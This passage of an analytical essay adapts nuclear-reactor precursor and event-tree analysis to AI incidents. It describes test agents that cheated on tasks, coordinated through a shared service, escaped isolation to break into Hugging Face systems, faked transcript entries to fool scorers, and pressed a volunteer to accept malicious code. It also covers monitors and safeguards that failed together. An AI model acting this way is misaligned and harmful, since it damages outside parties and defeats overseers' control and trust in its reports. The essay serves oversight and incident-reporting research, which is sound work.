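Wortman and colleagues argue that the covariance can never be negative, because an upset does not repair broken equipment, and that a calculated CDF is therefore always too low by an unknown amount. But plants can postpone work on a diesel generator when a storm is forecast and do major maintenance while the reactor is shut down. Both practices shift equipment outages to times when upsets are less likely or less dangerous, which could make the covariance negative. After such precautions, and after analysts have modeled the links they know of, the remaining covariance is probably still positive at most plants.

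Siu and colleagues, writing five years before this paper, defend CDF on more modest grounds. They say a CDF expresses what analysts know about a plant in its present state, and they do not claim that risk assessments predict the future. They say regulators use the mean CDF because it is well defined, is easy to compute and partly reflects uncertainty, but they admit that the mean has no intuitive meaning. For example, if a plant's CDF has a lognormal distribution with a 90 percent range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the most likely value is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, the median is 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

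This account answers the argument about existence. Estimating the chance of core damage next year does not require a limit over infinite time, and the critics' own equations contain a momentary rate of core damage that can be averaged over one year. The NRC also often relies on the difference between two CDFs from the same model, in which many errors cancel. This cancellation only partly answers the argument about bias, because taking a generator out of service can also change the covariance.

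The accident record limits how much risk assessments could be underestimating the average core-damage frequency of a whole fleet. American assessments average about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the record since 1980 is hard to reconcile with a true average above 7 × 10⁻⁴. The assessments are therefore unlikely to be too low by more than a factor of about 13, or about 7 using the mid-1990s average of 10⁻⁴. The record sets no such limit for a single plant, whose assessment could be too low by a factor of 25 without anyone noticing during the plant's operating life.

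## Could minor AI failures be scored the same way?

The reactor program started with about 19,400 event reports and one core-damage accident. AI developers have had no catastrophe, but they now have some well-documented failures. Some of these involve agents, which are AI models that work through a long series of steps with software tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents being tested at a British government institute tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

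Estimating the probability of a more serious AI failure from minor ones would require what the NRC has for reactors: a defined accident, mandatory reporting, a measure of exposure, a model of the safeguards with measured failure rates, and conditions stable enough for past rates to apply.

### What would count as core damage

Core damage works well as an end point because engineers can agree on whether it has happened and it comes before any harm to the public. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings.

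Legislators have tried to define the outcome. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Investigators could count such events, but the definition covers cases with almost nothing in common, such as an attack on a power grid and an engineered virus. Safeguards against one don't protect against the other, so each would need its own event trees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes the most extreme outcome and lists contributing factors, including weak safeguards, but does not weight them or convert them into a probability.

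A narrower end state, such as AI agents taking control of computers outside the developer's network without permission, would be easier to use because investigators could usually tell from logs whether it had happened. But the Hugging Face break-in would then be an accident with a score of 1, like Three Mile Island. If the end state is mass casualties, the same break-in is a precursor, many steps short of the accident. Analysts could estimate the risk of the narrower end state, but they would learn little about the risk of catastrophe.

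### Who has to report

Reactor licensees must report the loss of a safety system even if nobody needed it, and most precursors are faults of this kind.

Rules for AI are newer and less specific. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define the term. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

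Both state laws focus on severe harm, unlike the reactor rule, which focuses on equipment. How useful New York's reports will be for precursor analysis depends on how minor an incident can be and still count as "critical." A reactor rule limited to critical events would have covered Three Mile Island and probably the Browns Ferry fire, but few of the many failed diesel tests on the NRC's lists today.

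*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a broader definition of an incident, noting that nuclear power and other security-critical sectors include near misses in theirs. Developers would write a structured argument that their system is safe enough, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be a reportable incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. This removes the need for a list of equipment, but the paper acknowledges that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. The NRC avoids this problem by writing the equipment list itself.

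Researchers rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) considers them reasonable sources for classifying harms but warns of reporting bias. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop added that developers tend to publicize successes and that records often omit what the AI contributed. Mandatory reporting would not fix everything, since a National Academy of Engineering workshop on accident precursors heard that reporting systems in other industries also miss many kinds of near miss. But researchers cannot estimate how often incidents occur from published ones alone, because nobody knows what fraction of all incidents is published.

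### What to divide by

Reactor-years work as a unit because a year at one large reactor involves roughly the same exposure as a year at another. An AI model may answer a question in seconds or work alone for days with internet access, and these uses carry different risks.

The clearest published count comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran agents through a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

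AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If the runs were independent, the overall rate could plausibly lie between about 4 and 15 percent because of chance alone. They were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The overall rate is also an average across models, and it describes none of them well.

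The 8 percent is not a rate for AI in ordinary use, because AISI designed the test to find out what the models could do at their most capable. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. All 122 runs used versions of one type of task, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

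A diesel generator's monthly test is more informative because it resembles the emergency that the generator is there for. AISI's result is closer to one factor in a longer calculation:

unsanctioned actions per year = runs per year under such conditions × P(unsanctioned action, given the conditions) × P(the safeguards miss it)

The test estimates the middle factor for one kind of task and says nothing about the other two.

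The Hugging Face incident shows how much the middle factor can depend on the task. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software through a known flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks could therefore change the measured rate more than many changes to the model would.

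### Models of the safeguards

The NRC's plant models multiply failure rates for pumps, valves and people. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this method does not carry over directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also find ways to fail that its designers never listed.

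Their alternative keeps the structure of a probabilistic risk assessment but replaces measured rates with ranges. Assessors trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity to within about an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions so that others can see where they disagree. But the likelihood is still the assessor's judgment, and documenting it doesn't replace data on actual failures.

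*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is closer to reactor practice. It uses event trees and fault trees and assigns a probability to each step between a hazard and a harm. Jackson and colleagues, who credit the method to Murray and others, describe it as a six-step process in which analysts multiply the frequency of attempts by the chance of completing each stage and by the damage done. Experts convert a model's test scores into the probabilities, and the method also includes experiments in which language models stand in for the experts.

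Jackson and colleagues raise two objections that would apply to any such model. First, most current models assume that the steps are independent. This is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Checking the assumption gets harder as the model grows, because ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be linked. Second, analysts cannot compare the predictions with outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and the precursors that might stand in for them are "not well documented".

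Few researchers seem to have tried precursor analysis itself on AI. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots, which have accidents often enough to study. About 73 percent of the accidents involved at least two warning signs within 1.5 seconds of each other, and the study's model estimates a chance of about 0.8 that an accident occurs when three different signs coincide. The 73 percent figure does not show how often two signs overlapped and the robot stayed upright. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites Mylius's 2024 attempt to have language models infer fault trees from incident reports, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent.

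### The Hugging Face break-in as an event tree

OpenAI's report contains enough detail to draw a rough event tree. Another source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so most of what follows about the safeguards is OpenAI's own account.

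OpenAI ran the ExploitGym agents in a closed environment without direct internet access and meant to isolate them from one another, but all of them could fetch software from a shared internal service. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in the shared service, and then used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work.

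| Branch | What happened | Measured failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with tasks they cannot solve look for a way to cheat (initiating event) | Many did | No published frequency |
| The model's training keeps it within its task | Failed: about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | None that applies outside this test |
| Filters and instructions from OpenAI's public products stop the agent | OpenAI was not using them in the test | None; preliminary tests afterwards |
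| Agents cannot communicate with each other | Failed | None |
| Network controls keep agents off the internet | Blocked a direct attempt, then failed | None |
| Staff notice and stop the test in time | Failed | None |
| Hugging Face's defenses keep the agents out | Failed in part: agents ran commands on 41 production machines | None |
| Hugging Face limits the damage | Held in part: the company cut off access on 13 July, and a change the agents proposed to its code never took effect | None |

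None of the eight rows has a usable measured probability. The closest is from OpenAI's test of its product safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions around its public ChatGPT models could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That figure is preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. It is also a ratio, so an analyst would need the starting rate to calculate the chance that the safeguards fail.

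If the end state is anything worse than control of an outside company's computers, the score depends on what the agents would have done with more time or better access. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

### Warnings before July

Precursor analysis is more useful if it can flag a weakness before the accident, and OpenAI had several opportunities to do this. On 26 May agents used the shared service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed unauthorized access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. Responders found the intrusion on 5 July, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. The tests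 resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Suppose an analyst had scored the situation on 6 July. The isolation between agents and the block on internet access had both failed, and OpenAI was running the tests without its product safeguards. A break-in at another company needed only three more things: agents that turned on an outside target, staff who did not notice in time, and a target with weak enough defenses. If the analyst could say only that each had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the score would be

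between 0.1³ = 0.001 and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

That range is too wide to support a frequency estimate, but even its lower end would reach the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC set that threshold for core damage, which is far worse than a stolen password, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Still, the analyst would have had good reason to keep the tests stopped, and could have reached that conclusion by listing the remaining safeguards. The same was true of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

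Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this analysis, because the company did not describe the earlier events publicly until August, after the break-in. A reactor licensee would have had to report comparable events.

Another problem, which reactor analysts never face, is that an AI system may alter the record of its own failure. Many agents aimed to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All appeared to be small tests, but METR could not rule out others that were harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its own graders and monitors ultimately use. The two statements may concern different records, but anyone compiling an incident database would need to know which records an agent could have reached.

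### Safeguards that fail together

At the imaginary plant, a shared cause raised the chance that a second diesel train would fail from 1 percent to 6 percent. The dependence at OpenAI looks much stronger. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents the company launched joined the attack, or at most a few percent. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

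Part of that difference comes from selection, since the agents that found the board were already trying to cheat, and part comes from influence. METR found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the others, even though they recognized that it was outside their task. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. A redundant pump adds safety because it usually works when its neighbor fails, but many copies of one model that can talk to each other add very little.

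The safeguards around the agents also shared a weak point. The service that supplied software also carried messages between agents and gave them a way onto the internet, so one component undid two safeguards, much as the sump at Davis-Besse could have disabled every emergency cooling train. OpenAI has since removed the service from its research environment and is adding separate layers of network control. It is also expanding its use of AI systems that read agents' reasoning and alert staff. These monitors may share blind spots with the models they watch, and a risk model that treats them as independent could be wrong by a large factor.

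### Rates that do not stay put

The 1982 estimate could not serve as a forecast because plants change after failures. For AI, the equivalent changes can happen in days, and agents, unlike valves, can look for a way around a repair. After the rebuild of 6 July, the agents found another route to the internet in about two days.

Training can also raise the failure rate. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its internal model, it found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for them. OpenAI stopped using the model on 25 July, so measurements of it apply only indirectly to its successors.

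AISI acknowledged a related mistake. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier AI models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities improved. Pooling a rate over several generations of AI models would repeat this mistake. Jackson and colleagues suggest building new risk models frequently as one remedy, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

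### Whether it is worth trying

The best argument for a precursor program for AI is that most of its benefits do not require an accurate estimate of total risk. Basin and colleagues rejected the frequency estimate from the 1982 events but accepted the ranking, which was what pointed to real weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that if several rough models of AI risk identify the same safeguard as most important, that agreement may be more useful for decisions than the absolute figures.

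Drawing an event tree also makes people state which safeguards they are relying on. OpenAI's responders treated the early July intrusion as a fault in one service and fixed it. An event tree shows the same intrusion as the loss of two safeguards while a third was switched off. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the break-in "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one. If she is right, it would be a mistake to wait for better statistics.

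People could rely on a score for more than it can support. A probability of catastrophe calculated today would multiply several guesses, treat linked safeguards as independent and apply a past model's behavior to the next one. The regulator's experience with reactors suggests how people would use it. Duke's low estimate for a dam failure helped keep a flood wall unimproved for years, and people could similarly use a low score for an AI incident to justify restarting a test. Adding up the scores of near misses would also overcount the risk, as it does for reactors. On present evidence, I would not publish such a total, even with wide error bars.

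A program that reviews failures one at a time is more defensible. For each serious failure, developers would report which safeguards failed, which held, which they had switched off, and how many similar runs had passed without trouble. This requires investigators with access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehavior back to the training that caused it and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

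Some failure rates could then come from tests, as they do for diesel generators. A developer could plant examples of known misbehavior in its own logs and count how many its monitors miss. If the monitors caught all of 300 varied examples, the chance of missing one of that kind would probably be below 1 percent. The result would apply only to the kinds of misbehavior in the test and the model that produced them, so the developer would have to repeat the test with every new model.
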